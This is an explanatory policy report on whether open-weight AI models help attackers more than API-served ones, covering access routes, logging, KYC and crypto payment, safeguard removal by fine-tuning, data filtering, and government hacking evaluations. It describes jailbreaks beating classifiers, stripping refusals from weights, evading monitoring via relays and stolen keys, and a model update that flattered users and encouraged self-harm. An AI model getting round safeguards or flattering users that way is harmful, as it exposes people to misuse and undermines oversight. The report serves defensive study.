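# Do open-weight AI models help attackers more than API-served ones, and does cryptocurrency payment weaken access controls?

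## How do people get access to an AI model, and who can see or stop them?

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that training produced, so anyone with enough hardware can run and alter it. An API-served model, or closed model, stays on servers that its developer controls, and people can use it only by sending requests. Anthropic's Claude and most of OpenAI's GPT models are API-served. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's Llama 4 have open weights. Both kinds can help people write software, study chemistry or cause harm. People who work on AI policy disagree about how much the difference matters to an attacker, and about how well an API protects against misuse once strangers can buy access through a middleman with cryptocurrency.

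### Weights, inference and API keys

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, plus a fairly short program that combines them with an input. Training sets the values of the weights, and the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says this costs hundreds of millions of dollars for leading models. After training, the weights are a file that is cheap to copy.

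"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source". Most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and training code, and some attach licence conditions, as Meta does with Llama. These restrictions do little to prevent misuse, because a person who has the weights can run the model and retrain it without the original data, and someone planning a crime is unlikely to obey a licence.

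Running a trained model is called inference. The computer splits the user's prompt into tokens (words or fragments of words), combines them with the model's weights, and produces the answer one token at a time. The practical obstacle is memory. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, in its model card. The hardware has to hold all of them, even though only 104 billion are used to produce any one token. At about half a byte each, they take up roughly 1.4 terabytes, the figure given in *Kimi K3*, a guide from the processor rental company Vast.ai. A top gaming graphics card has 32 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill more than forty of them.

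Most people use AI models without handling the weights. They type into a chat application, or their software sends requests to an API (application programming interface), which returns the model's output and charges by the token. To use an API, a customer opens an account, adds a means of payment and creates an API key, a long secret string that the customer's software attaches to every request. The provider uses the key to identify which account to bill. But anyone who copies the key can run up charges on that account, and the provider can't tell from the key alone who sent a request.

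### Six routes to a model

The table is ordered from the most developer control to the least. "Knows the customer" can mean anything from a passport check to an email address and a successful payment.

| Route | Who sees the prompts | Who knows the customer | Who can cut access off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own API | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Cloud company's API | The cloud company, and in some arrangements the developer | The cloud company | The cloud company, or the developer by withdrawing the model |
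| Lawful aggregator | The company serving the model; the aggregator passes them on | The aggregator | The aggregator or the company serving the model |
| Open-weight model on someone else's servers | The host | The host | The host, for its own service only |
| Rented processors | Normally only the user | The rental company | The rental company, by stopping the machine |
| One's own hardware | Only the user | Nobody | Nobody |

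A developer can in principle see everything sent through its own API. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, which may include prompts, responses and the results of automated classifiers. Some customers can apply to have their content left out of the logs. They then become responsible for making sure their users follow OpenAI's policies, and OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw the exemption for particular models when it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks.

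Anthropic has moved towards keeping more records. Under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, in force since June 2026, prompts and outputs for its most capable models are kept for 30 days on every platform that offers them, because some attacks show up only across many requests. Banks and other regulated firms found this hard to accept. As a compromise, described in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, eligible businesses can store the logs in their own cloud accounts while Anthropic's automated systems scan them. Warnings go to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee needs to read anything. This seems reasonable for a bank whose key has been stolen, but it would be a poor arrangement if the customer itself were misusing the model, which is presumably why only eligible businesses can use it.

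Customers can also get access to a model through a cloud company. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to other companies' models through its Bedrock service and runs them in accounts that the developers cannot access. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps all traffic to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days (eligible large customers are exempt until the end of 2026), its own staff may review what classifiers flag, and it does not share the retained text with Anthropic. Anthropic therefore depends on AWS to notice and suspend anyone who misuses Claude on Bedrock. With Claude Platform on AWS, a separate product, Anthropic holds the retained data.

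A developer can still withdraw a model from all users, even when another company serves it. According to InfoQ (2026), AWS announced on June 12 that Anthropic wanted Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 shut off for every customer because a US export control directive required it. The models had been on Bedrock for three days. The developer of an open-weight model could not have complied in the same way, because other people would already have had copies on their own disks.

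An aggregator gives customers access to many companies' models through one account and one balance. OpenRouter, a large lawful aggregator, describes itself as a proxy. It forwards each request to a company that serves the chosen model and tries another if that company returns an error. Relays also forward requests, but they resell access without the provider's permission. By default, OpenRouter stores metadata about each request, such as the number of tokens, and discards the text. It makes exceptions for suspected child sexual abuse material and for certain models where it or the provider may retain prompts to prevent abuse. Each company that serves the models also has its own logging and retention rules, which OpenRouter publishes.

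When a customer uses an aggregator, the company serving the model receives the prompt, while the aggregator holds the account and the payment record. Someone has to match the two before anyone can ban the right person. OpenRouter gives providers a channel for reporting abusive accounts, and its terms, as logged in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, allow it to suspend keys and accounts. This can work if the company serving the model looks at its traffic and the aggregator acts on the report.

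A company can serve an open-weight model without any relationship with its developer. Many firms download published weights and sell inference on them through what looks to the customer like any other API. The host decides whether to log or filter prompts and ban users. AWS, for example, keeps flagged traffic to OpenAI's closed models for up to 30 days, but exempts OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models on the same service from that rule. The developer of an open-weight model therefore cannot ensure that anyone monitors its use, and a user banned by one host can go to another.

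People who rent processors and install the model themselves don't need a hosting company either. According to Vast.ai, Kimi K3 runs on a single machine with eight of NVIDIA's B300 data-centre chips, which many teams could not afford to buy but can rent on demand. The rental company knows the account, the payment and the hours of use, and it can switch the machine off. But because it is selling machine time, it ordinarily has no reason to see the model's inputs and outputs.

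Finally, users can run a model on their own hardware. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in August 2025 that one gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models that match the best from 6 to 12 months earlier. The group added that small open models are more likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be longer. The estimate is also more than a year old, and the largest open-weight models are far too big for such a card. Still, a user can run a capable model at home without an account, and no one can revoke access once the model is downloaded.

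Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, places the critical boundary at the point where weights become public. Before that point, according to Toh and Jain (2026) in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, a developer can monitor use, limit its rate, detect odd activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. The developer can do none of this for a downloaded copy. Download sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual misusers, but a motivated person can find a copy posted elsewhere. Theft of a closed model's weights would also remove the developer's control over the stolen copy, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025.

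Open-weight and API-served models do differ in who can monitor their use, but a developer can lose some visibility even when its model is served through an API. For example, a developer whose model runs on Amazon Bedrock already relies on someone else to read the logs.

### Uplift and marginal uplift

Uplift is how much using a model increases an attacker's speed, scale or chance of success. Marginal uplift is the part of that increase the attacker could not have got from the best alternative.

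Suppose someone with no repair experience has a 20% chance of fixing a leaking dishwasher in an afternoon unaided, a 60% chance with free repair videos, and a 70% chance with a chatbot. The chatbot's uplift is 50 percentage points, measured against no help, but its marginal uplift is only 10 points, measured against the videos. A second chatbot exactly as good as the first would have the same uplift but no marginal uplift, because the first is already available.

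Bengio and colleagues describe the same idea at the scale of society. They call it marginal risk, meaning how much a release raises risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. This is a sensible way to judge a single release, but it has two weaknesses. First, Zhang points out that comparisons need a shared picture of what would have happened otherwise, which is often hard to establish. Second, small increases add up, so five releases that each add 4 points may all look acceptable at the time but together add 20.

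How much open weights or API access helps an attacker depends on what else the attacker could use. A weaker open-weight model may add little if the attacker can already reach a stronger closed model through a middleman. An anonymous API account may also add little if good enough weights are free to download. Comparing either one with a search engine would miss that each can substitute for the other.

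### Know-your-customer checks

In a know-your-customer (KYC) check, a business establishes who a customer is before or while serving them. The term comes from banking, where anti-money-laundering laws require banks to identify new customers, keep records and report suspicious transactions. A US bank generally has to collect a name, date of birth, address and identification number before it opens a personal account. The reasoning is that criminals will eventually need a bank to move their money, and that governments can supervise banks more easily than they can find criminals.

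Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, traces the idea of know-your-customer (KYC) schemes for AI to Egan and Heim, who argued that the US government should require them of companies that rent out computing power for advanced AI development. These companies would serve as a chokepoint, as banks do in financial regulation. Ansari thinks the argument also applies to using models, since the same companies often handle both training and use, but that nobody has worked out how to do this in practice. Training customers tend to be large, identifiable and committed to long jobs, whereas API customers send huge numbers of small requests, many of them written by programs. Checking individual prompts also intrudes on privacy in a way that checking a training run does not.

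A know-your-customer (KYC) check covers whoever opened the account, but it may reveal nothing about someone using that account with a borrowed or stolen key.

### Cryptocurrency

A cryptocurrency is digital money whose payments are recorded on a ledger that many computers keep in agreement, without a bank. Most of these ledgers are public, so anyone can see how much one address sent to another and when. An address is a string of characters that a user's software generates, and getting one doesn't require giving a name. Payments are therefore pseudonymous, but an investigator who links an address to a person can also see the past payments from that address.

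Cryptocurrency is usually linked to a person's name at an exchange, a business that swaps it for ordinary money. Many exchanges check identity because the law requires it, but some do not. Stablecoins are cryptocurrencies whose price is tied to an ordinary currency, usually the US dollar, which makes them convenient for buying services priced in dollars. OpenRouter accepts one of them, USDC, alongside bank cards and Alipay, and doing so is not improper.

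A bank normally identifies a customer before issuing a card, so a seller who takes cards gets some benefit from the bank's know-your-customer (KYC) checks without doing any of its own. A seller who takes stablecoins may know only what it asks the buyer for at sign-up, which could be just an email address.

An attacker choosing among these routes has two possible advantages. Running the weights on their own machine may let them do things they could not do through an API whose operator is watching. If they use the API instead, it may help them that the operator doesn't know who they are.

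## Why should a monitored API be harder to misuse than downloadable weights?

The case that open weights are easier to misuse has two full recent statements, one by Bengio and colleagues and the other by Casper, O'Brien and colleagues in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). As a list of premises, it goes roughly like this:

1. A developer that serves its model through an API can use safeguards that make misuse harder.
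2. Most of these safeguards work only while the developer controls the computers the model runs on.
3. The rest are part of the weights, and anyone who holds the weights can undo them cheaply.
4. Nobody can recall published weights, so the developer can't correct a mistake after release.
5. Attackers have the skill and hardware to use open weights, or can get help from someone who does.

So, of two equally capable models, the one with open weights is easier to misuse.

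The conclusion compares equally capable models. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best API-served ones, so in practice an attacker may be choosing between a weaker model with no working safeguards and a stronger one with several. The conclusion is also only about how easy misuse is, so someone could accept all five premises and still think that publishing weights does more good than harm.

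Some companies that publish weights accept much of the argument. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) concede that releasing weights removes customer checks, limits on the model's inputs and outputs, and oversight of where it runs. Several of them work for Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the open-weight GLM models, and the rest work for Concordia AI, a safety organisation. Thinking Machines, the American developer of the open-weight model Inkling, makes a similar concession about refusals in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. These concessions are more credible than the same points from a company that sells API access, because they go against the developers' commercial interest.

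### What each safeguard needs

| Safeguard | What it needs | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Users who can't change the weights | Comes with the download, but the user can undo it |
| Input and output classifiers | Requests that pass through the developer's servers | The user can leave them out |
| Monitoring across conversations | Stored logs and a way to tell which requests come from one user | Gone |
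| Bans | Accounts that are hard to replace | Gone, because there is no account |
| Staged release | Weights that stay private in the early stages | Over, though defences built in the meantime remain |
| Patching | Control of the copy people are using | The developer can offer a fix, and users can ignore it |
| Withdrawal | Control of every copy | Gone |

Only refusal training, which teaches a model to turn down harmful requests, is part of the weights. Classifiers are separate programs that check users' inputs and the model's outputs and block whatever looks dangerous. A developer can publish a classifier alongside its weights, but whoever runs the model decides whether to use the classifier. Tse and colleagues still think publishing one is worthwhile because it prevents some accidents and deters unsophisticated users. EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open-weight models itself,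 argues more generally in its blog post *Deep Ignorance* that suppressing knowledge a model already has is plausible only when people use the model through an interface its developer monitors.

Monitoring and bans depend on each other. Spotting a suspicious pattern in the logs achieves little unless the developer can ban the person responsible. Relays and stolen accounts weaken both, because the provider sees somebody else's account. With open weights, the developer has no logs and can only look for indirect signs of misuse. Tse and colleagues suggest studying abuse of comparable API-served models, watching the modified versions that people publish, and sharing warnings between companies. They admit that these measures don't close the gap.

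Staged release means widening access step by step, for example from a few security firms to a public API and then to open weights. In August 2026, Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The model card, *GLM-5.3*, says that this ability developed faster than the company expected. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then Z.ai widened access and finally published the weights. OpenAI and Anthropic have set no such end date for their restrictions. Organisations must register to use the two companies' models that are most capable of security exploits, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Two weeks is enough time for security teams to find and fix some flaws, but many organisations take longer to install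 a fix, and by then attackers can use the model too.

The difference is clearest when a developer needs to patch or withdraw a model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version for everyone who used the model. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. If someone had found a dangerous flaw in it, OpenAI could have published a corrected version, but people who wanted to exploit the flaw would have kept the old one.

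A developer can withdraw its own API-served model, but attackers may still have access to one that is nearly as good. When Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, other models remained available. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that Z.ai released its open-weight GLM-5.2 one day after the US government's restriction, and that it came third on one ranking, behind Fable 5 and another Claude model.

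Premise 4 still holds. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that open-weight models have "no undo button". A developer that serves a model through an API can publish the weights later, but it can't take them back once they are out. This is a good reason to wait when a developer is unsure how dangerous a model is.

Engineers have looked for ways to release a model while keeping some control over its use, but none is ready for large models. A developer could keep part of the model on its own servers, but Casper and colleagues report that attackers can easily reconstruct a small missing part, at least in small models. A developer could also encrypt the model so that it works only on inputs the developer has approved. Current encryption methods can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, but Kimi K3 has tens of thousands of times more.

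### Why trained refusals come off so easily

A model gets most of its knowledge from the first stage of training, on trillions of tokens of text. Refusal training comes afterwards and is much shorter. It changes how the model responds to dangerous questions but leaves most of its earlier knowledge in place. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, describes safety training as often acting like a "wrapper" around capabilities that remain.

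Anyone who has the weights can train the model further. Training it to stop refusing takes far less work than teaching it chemistry would, because the chemistry is already in the weights. An API customer usually can't change the weights and has to look for a prompt that gets past the refusals.

Tse and colleagues cite evidence that retraining a model on ordinary, harmless data can also weaken its refusals, even unintentionally. When someone weakens them on purpose, other people can download the resulting model. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already produced thousands of open-weight text models with safeguards deliberately disabled.

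Researchers have tried to build sturdier safeguards with "unlearning" methods, which aim to make a trained model forget a dangerous subject instead of just declining to discuss it, but the results so far are poor. Bengio, Clare and colleagues, in an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), found that further training on fewer than 100 examples could reverse these methods. According to Casper and colleagues, a defence's inventors often report that it holds up against thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but in outside tests the best defences lasted only several hundred training steps, where a step is one small update to the weights. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

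Even a defence that withstood thousands of training steps might not stop many people. Casper and colleagues estimate that an attack of that length could take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Getting suitable training data may be harder than paying for the computing, but they say it is unclear how much of an obstacle this is.

Because an open-weight model's refusals can be removed, its developer needs to know how dangerous the model is without them. Few developers have published an answer. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing deliberately retrained versions before release. OpenAI found that these versions did not reach its threshold for high capability. Thinking Machines has since trained versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests, tested them on weapons-related and hacking tasks, and found no new uplift compared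 with already available open-weight models. Both results are reassuring about how much these two models can do, but neither shows that their safeguards hold. A more capable model with equally weak safeguards could fail the same test.

### Leaving the dangerous material out

Since knowledge is so hard to remove from a trained model, a developer could instead remove dangerous documents from the training data before training starts, which is called data filtering. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind EleutherAI's blog post, tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers trained one model on ordinary data and others on filtered data. The stricter filter removed documents that mentioned certain terms from dual-use biology, which were 8 to 9% of all documents. A milder filter used a classifier to put some harmless documents back. Filtering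 took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. They did much worse on a test of biology knowledge used as a proxy for knowledge useful in making weapons, and no better than chance when they had to complete an answer without seeing a list of options. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing material. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much retraining as the best defences added after training could withstand.

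However, O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could still use the missing information when it was put in the prompt, as a search tool would do. None of the defences they tested withstood retraining combined with supplied information. A model without biology knowledge may be worse at finding the right papers, as a layperson is, but Casper and colleagues knew of no one who had tested this in large models. The models O'Brien and colleagues tested were also weak. The researchers stopped once the unfiltered model scored 50% on a four-option biology test, where guessing gives 25%.

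Other filtering results are mixed. At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues removed material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training data, as described in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33% relative to random guessing, and the model kept its useful abilities, but much of the harmful capability remained. OpenAI's researchers found one version of filtering ineffective on gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works better for whole fields of science than for narrow topics or for tendencies such as producing abusive text.

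It is hard to find all the dangerous material in a training set. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) identifies accurate labelling at scale as the critical challenge, since there are far too many documents for people to check. A mostly harmless document may also contain a few dangerous sentences. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used ordinary medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, because models small enough for them to train can't do anything very dangerous. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the fraction was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering worked better as the models got larger.

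Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also used medicine as a stand-in for the unwanted subject and filtered it out of the training data, but they then trained their models against it as well. After every 50 steps of ordinary training, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents. To measure resistance, they counted the tokens of medical text needed to bring each model up to the level of an unfiltered one. Their largest model, with about a billion parameters, needed 100,000 tokens after filtering alone and 2.09 million, about 20 times as many, when the extra steps were added. The advantage was only threefold in their smallest model, so the method may become more useful at larger sizes.

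But 2.09 million tokens is still very little, about 0.01% of the model's original training data, and every defence Glarou and Jaggi tested eventually failed. Filtering failed after 100,000 tokens in their experiment, whereas O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted 300 million, but the two experiments measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted medical text, which probably improves as soon as the model picks up the style. O'Brien and colleagues asked questions about specific facts, and a model could recover the style of medical writing long before it could answer such questions. Neither experiment measured how filtering affects a complete harmful task, which a developer would need to know.

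Developers may also be able to store dangerous knowledge in a removable part of the model. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) added a separate block of weights for each sensitive subject, such as virology, and let only that block learn from text on the subject. Deleting the block removed the knowledge about as well as filtering that text out of the training data would have. A developer could then publish the model without the block and offer the full version only to vetted users through its own API. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* reports that, in models of up to 5 billion parameters, the method resisted attempts to teach the knowledge back about as well as filtering did. Anthropic has not used the method in any Claude model, and warns that some dangerous abilities may be too mixed up with general knowledge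 to separate.

This worry applies more to hacking than to biology. Thinking Machines suggests that much of biology consists of experimental findings that a model has to get from particular documents and can't easily work out. Finding a security flaw depends more on understanding code, which almost every customer wants a model to do. GLM-5.3 seems to be an example, since it got better at both coding and exploiting flaws during the same period of extra training, and Z.ai calls the second improvement "emergent". If this difference holds, filtering could one day make open weights much safer for biology but do little about cyberattacks.

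### API safeguards break too

The comparison so far has assumed premise 1, but API-served models have a poor record of resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. In their 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues describe a study that collected over 60,000 successful attacks from volunteers and other participants, and they report that attackers who got ten attempts succeeded about half the time. The ten-attempt figure covers models released up to July 2025, and the success rate was falling slightly, so it may be lower today. Rathi and Radford add that the classifiers around API-served models fall to jailbreaks that are easy to find.

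Monitoring still helps, as a rough calculation shows. If every attempt had the same independent chance of working, a 50% chance of success within ten attempts would mean about a 7% chance per attempt, or around 14 failures for each success. On an API, the developer can see those failures, ban the account and train its next model to resist the same trick. An attacker running downloaded weights loses only time on failures, and a method that works once will keep working on that copy.

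Real attempts are not independent, because a person who finds a wording that works can reuse it until the developer notices, and can share it with others. The advantage of an API therefore depends on how quickly the developer reacts and whether it can tell who is behind an account, and a developer that ignores its own warnings loses much of that advantage.

API-served models have several layers of protection. Someone who gets past the refusals may still run into a classifier, and one who gets past both may show up later in the logs. Open-weight models have only refusals and any filtering the developer did.

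Open weights can also help people attack API-served models. Bengio and colleagues note that attackers may be able to find weaknesses in a closed model by studying a similar open-weight one, where nobody is monitoring them. An attacker can also combine a weak unguarded model with a strong guarded one and accomplish more than with either alone.

### Few attackers own a data centre

The largest open-weight models, such as Kimi K3 and Inkling, are far too big for a home computer. Inkling has 975 billion parameters (Willison, 2026, *Inkling*). Retraining a model of this size takes expertise and more equipment than running it does. Tse and colleagues accept the objection in part, since they expect the risk from the largest models to be concentrated among well-resourced attackers.

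They reply that attackers can share the work. A professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for people who could never have done this themselves. This makes up for a lack of skill but not a lack of hardware, because a stripped copy of Kimi K3 is as big as the original. Someone without the hardware still has to rent processors or find a willing host, which gives a company another chance to notice the misuse.

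Premise 5 therefore holds for organised groups and for anyone content with a model that runs on a home computer. It is weakest for a lone attacker who wants one of the largest models. The protection against such attackers will probably shrink, because small models keep improving and computing keeps getting cheaper.

### What open weights are good for

Open weights also have many benefits, some of them for security. Defenders can adapt a model to their own systems and run it there without depending on a few companies. The team that won the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, retrained a model to find and fix software flaws. Thinking Machines points out that researchers learned how shallow refusals are only because they could study open models directly. Developers of API-served models can use that finding too.

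Open weights also let people use AI without sending their data to someone else. Bengio and colleagues mention this benefit, along with adapting models to languages that large developers neglect and giving poorer countries a part in AI development. Tse and colleagues add that open weights spread power beyond a small number of companies and governments.

A model can be both easier to misuse and more useful, so none of this contradicts the five premises. But it does affect how much extra misuse a reasonable person would accept, and whether the benefits can be had without publishing the weights.

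Developers can sometimes give limited access to a model without making its weights downloadable. Anthropic gave a small group of trusted organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of unknown software flaws, so that they could prepare their defences. A developer can also let vetted researchers study the weights under supervision, or let customers retrain a model that stays on its servers, as Thinking Machines does with its Tinker service. Customers can use such retraining services to override a model's safeguards, but the provider can monitor them and cut them off.

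Other benefits of open weights are harder to replace with an API. A hospital that isn't allowed to send patient records to another company gains little from a hosted service. A security team that relies on an API can lose access overnight, as Claude Fable 5's customers did. Thinking Machines says it doesn't know whether strong open-weight models would help attackers or defenders more overall. In cybersecurity, where an attacker needs only one unpatched flaw, much will depend on whether defenders can fix flaws faster than attackers find them.

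## How capable are open-weight models at harmful tasks compared with API-served ones?

On hacking tests, the best open-weight models of 2026 have done about as well as the best API-served models released four to seven months before them. During those months, defenders can use the stronger API-served models to find and fix security flaws before attackers can download a similar model. There is much less public evidence on biological weapons, and a good deal of it concerns models from 2025.

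Capability lag is the time between the release of an API-served model and of an open-weight model that matches it. The lag in general ability has been fairly short this year. Epoch AI, which combines many benchmark scores into a single index, found an average lag of four months since January 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days open-weight models took to match closed models' scores. On December 3, Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

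Scores for general ability predict harmful ability poorly, because a developer can improve a model's mathematics or writing without improving its hacking as much. Some government institutes therefore test hacking directly.

### Seventy tasks and a simulated network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the hacking ability of leading models since 2023. In July 2026 it published its first comparison of open-weight and closed models, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The comparison covers Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, each of which was a candidate for the best open-weight model at hacking when it was released.

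AISI first gave the models 70 narrow tasks, each testing one skill, such as finding a software flaw, attacking a website or working out what a program does without seeing its source code. It sorted the tasks by the experience a person would need. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, such as a data analyst. Another 25 suit an apprentice with one to three years in the field, 19 suit a practitioner with three to ten years, and 8 suit an expert with more than ten. Each model got five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

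GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at all four levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. The top level had only eight expert tasks, too few for a precise comparison. V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In similar tests AISI had run internally, open-weight models released between January and September 2025 lagged by 6 to 10 months.

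The institute also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with flaws for the model to find and exploit. They test whether a model can plan and carry out a whole attack without human help. In one called The Last Ones, the model starts with access to a company network of about 20 machines and has to complete 32 steps. AISI thinks this would take a human expert about 20 hours. It ran each model ten times, with a limit of 100 million tokens per run.

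GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the best models at hacking even when new. AISI's overall estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag therefore describes GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two open-weight models, while V4-Pro was further behind on this range.

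AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence than the results from the narrow tasks, because it has far fewer ranges. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. If the problem is planning, a developer might fix it by training the model on long coding or office tasks, without meaning to make it better at hacking.

The ranges were also easier than many real networks because they had no defenders fighting back and no penalty for setting off alarms. But AISI made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly. AISI also warns against drawing conclusions about anything other than hacking.

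The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar estimate with different tests. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the model's weights and ran them on its own servers. It found that the model's hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6. The model's overall ability was closer to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a lag of six months.

The gap in CAISI's scores also depends heavily on the task. On graduate-level science questions, the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 91% and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 93%. On ExploitBench, which requires a model to turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Mythos Preview 57%.

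### What an attack costs to run

The open-weight models were also cheaper. AISI calculated that a run of 100 million tokens on a cyber range cost about $85 with either Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

The $1.19 figure is a little misleading because V4-Pro didn't make much progress on the task. A fairer comparison uses only the narrow tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. In the first pair, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In the second, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28, so V4-Pro was about 45 times cheaper than a closed model of similar ability on tasks it can do reliably.

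These figures use the developers' advertised prices. AISI ran the open-weight models through other companies, so its costs may have differed, and an attacker who rents processors would pay by the hour instead. The savings matter little to someone attacking one valuable target, for whom $85 is a trivial expense. They matter more to someone trying the same attack on a thousand targets, which at the per-task prices would cost $280 with V4-Pro and $12,500 with Opus 4.5.

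### Following one capability from April

In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step range. AISI repeats this result in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Mythos Preview finished the range in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in two of ten, according to Digital Today. If open-weight models lag by four to seven months, one of them should have been able to complete it between August and November.

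The first success came slightly early. Moonshot released Kimi K3 through its API on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. AISI and CAISI tested the model in between, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. TechInformed confirms that Moonshot then published the weights. So less than four months after April, people with enough hardware could download a model that had completed the range.

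One success in ten is weak evidence of a dependable ability, since the true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, well ahead of GLM-5.2's 11 but behind the 22 Mythos Preview reached in April.

The closed models had meanwhile improved. By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the range in six of ten attempts, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). By July, the best American models reached step 28.5 on average. Kimi K3 was also much worse at writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. The most serious kind lets an attacker run any code on the target. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 wrote exploits of this kind for none of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the leading closed models did so for an average of 20.

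Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a closer match for the April models, in October and published its weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, on three newer ranges with stronger security. AISI calls it the first open-weight model to reach this level.

Mythos 5 is a successor to Mythos Preview, so Kimi K3.1 Pro can probably do most of what Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 could do in April. This is uncertain because AISI compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5 and used new ranges instead of The Last Ones. If it is true, open-weight models could complete an attack like this occasionally by late July and more dependably by November, the end of the predicted period.

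### What Kimi K3.1 Pro could and couldn't do

The easiest of the three newer ranges, called Doing Life, simulates a small company that follows basic security advice and has antivirus software on every machine. The model starts inside the network. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two of ten. Kimi K3.1 Pro averaged 20 of the range's 23 steps and Mythos 5 averaged 19, according to *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026).

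In a harder version, the model starts outside the network with no password. Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded once in ten attempts, while Mythos 5 reached step 21 but never finished. These differences are too small to show that Kimi K3.1 Pro is better, because with only ten attempts either model could easily have come out ahead by chance. AISI says it can't rule out modest differences.

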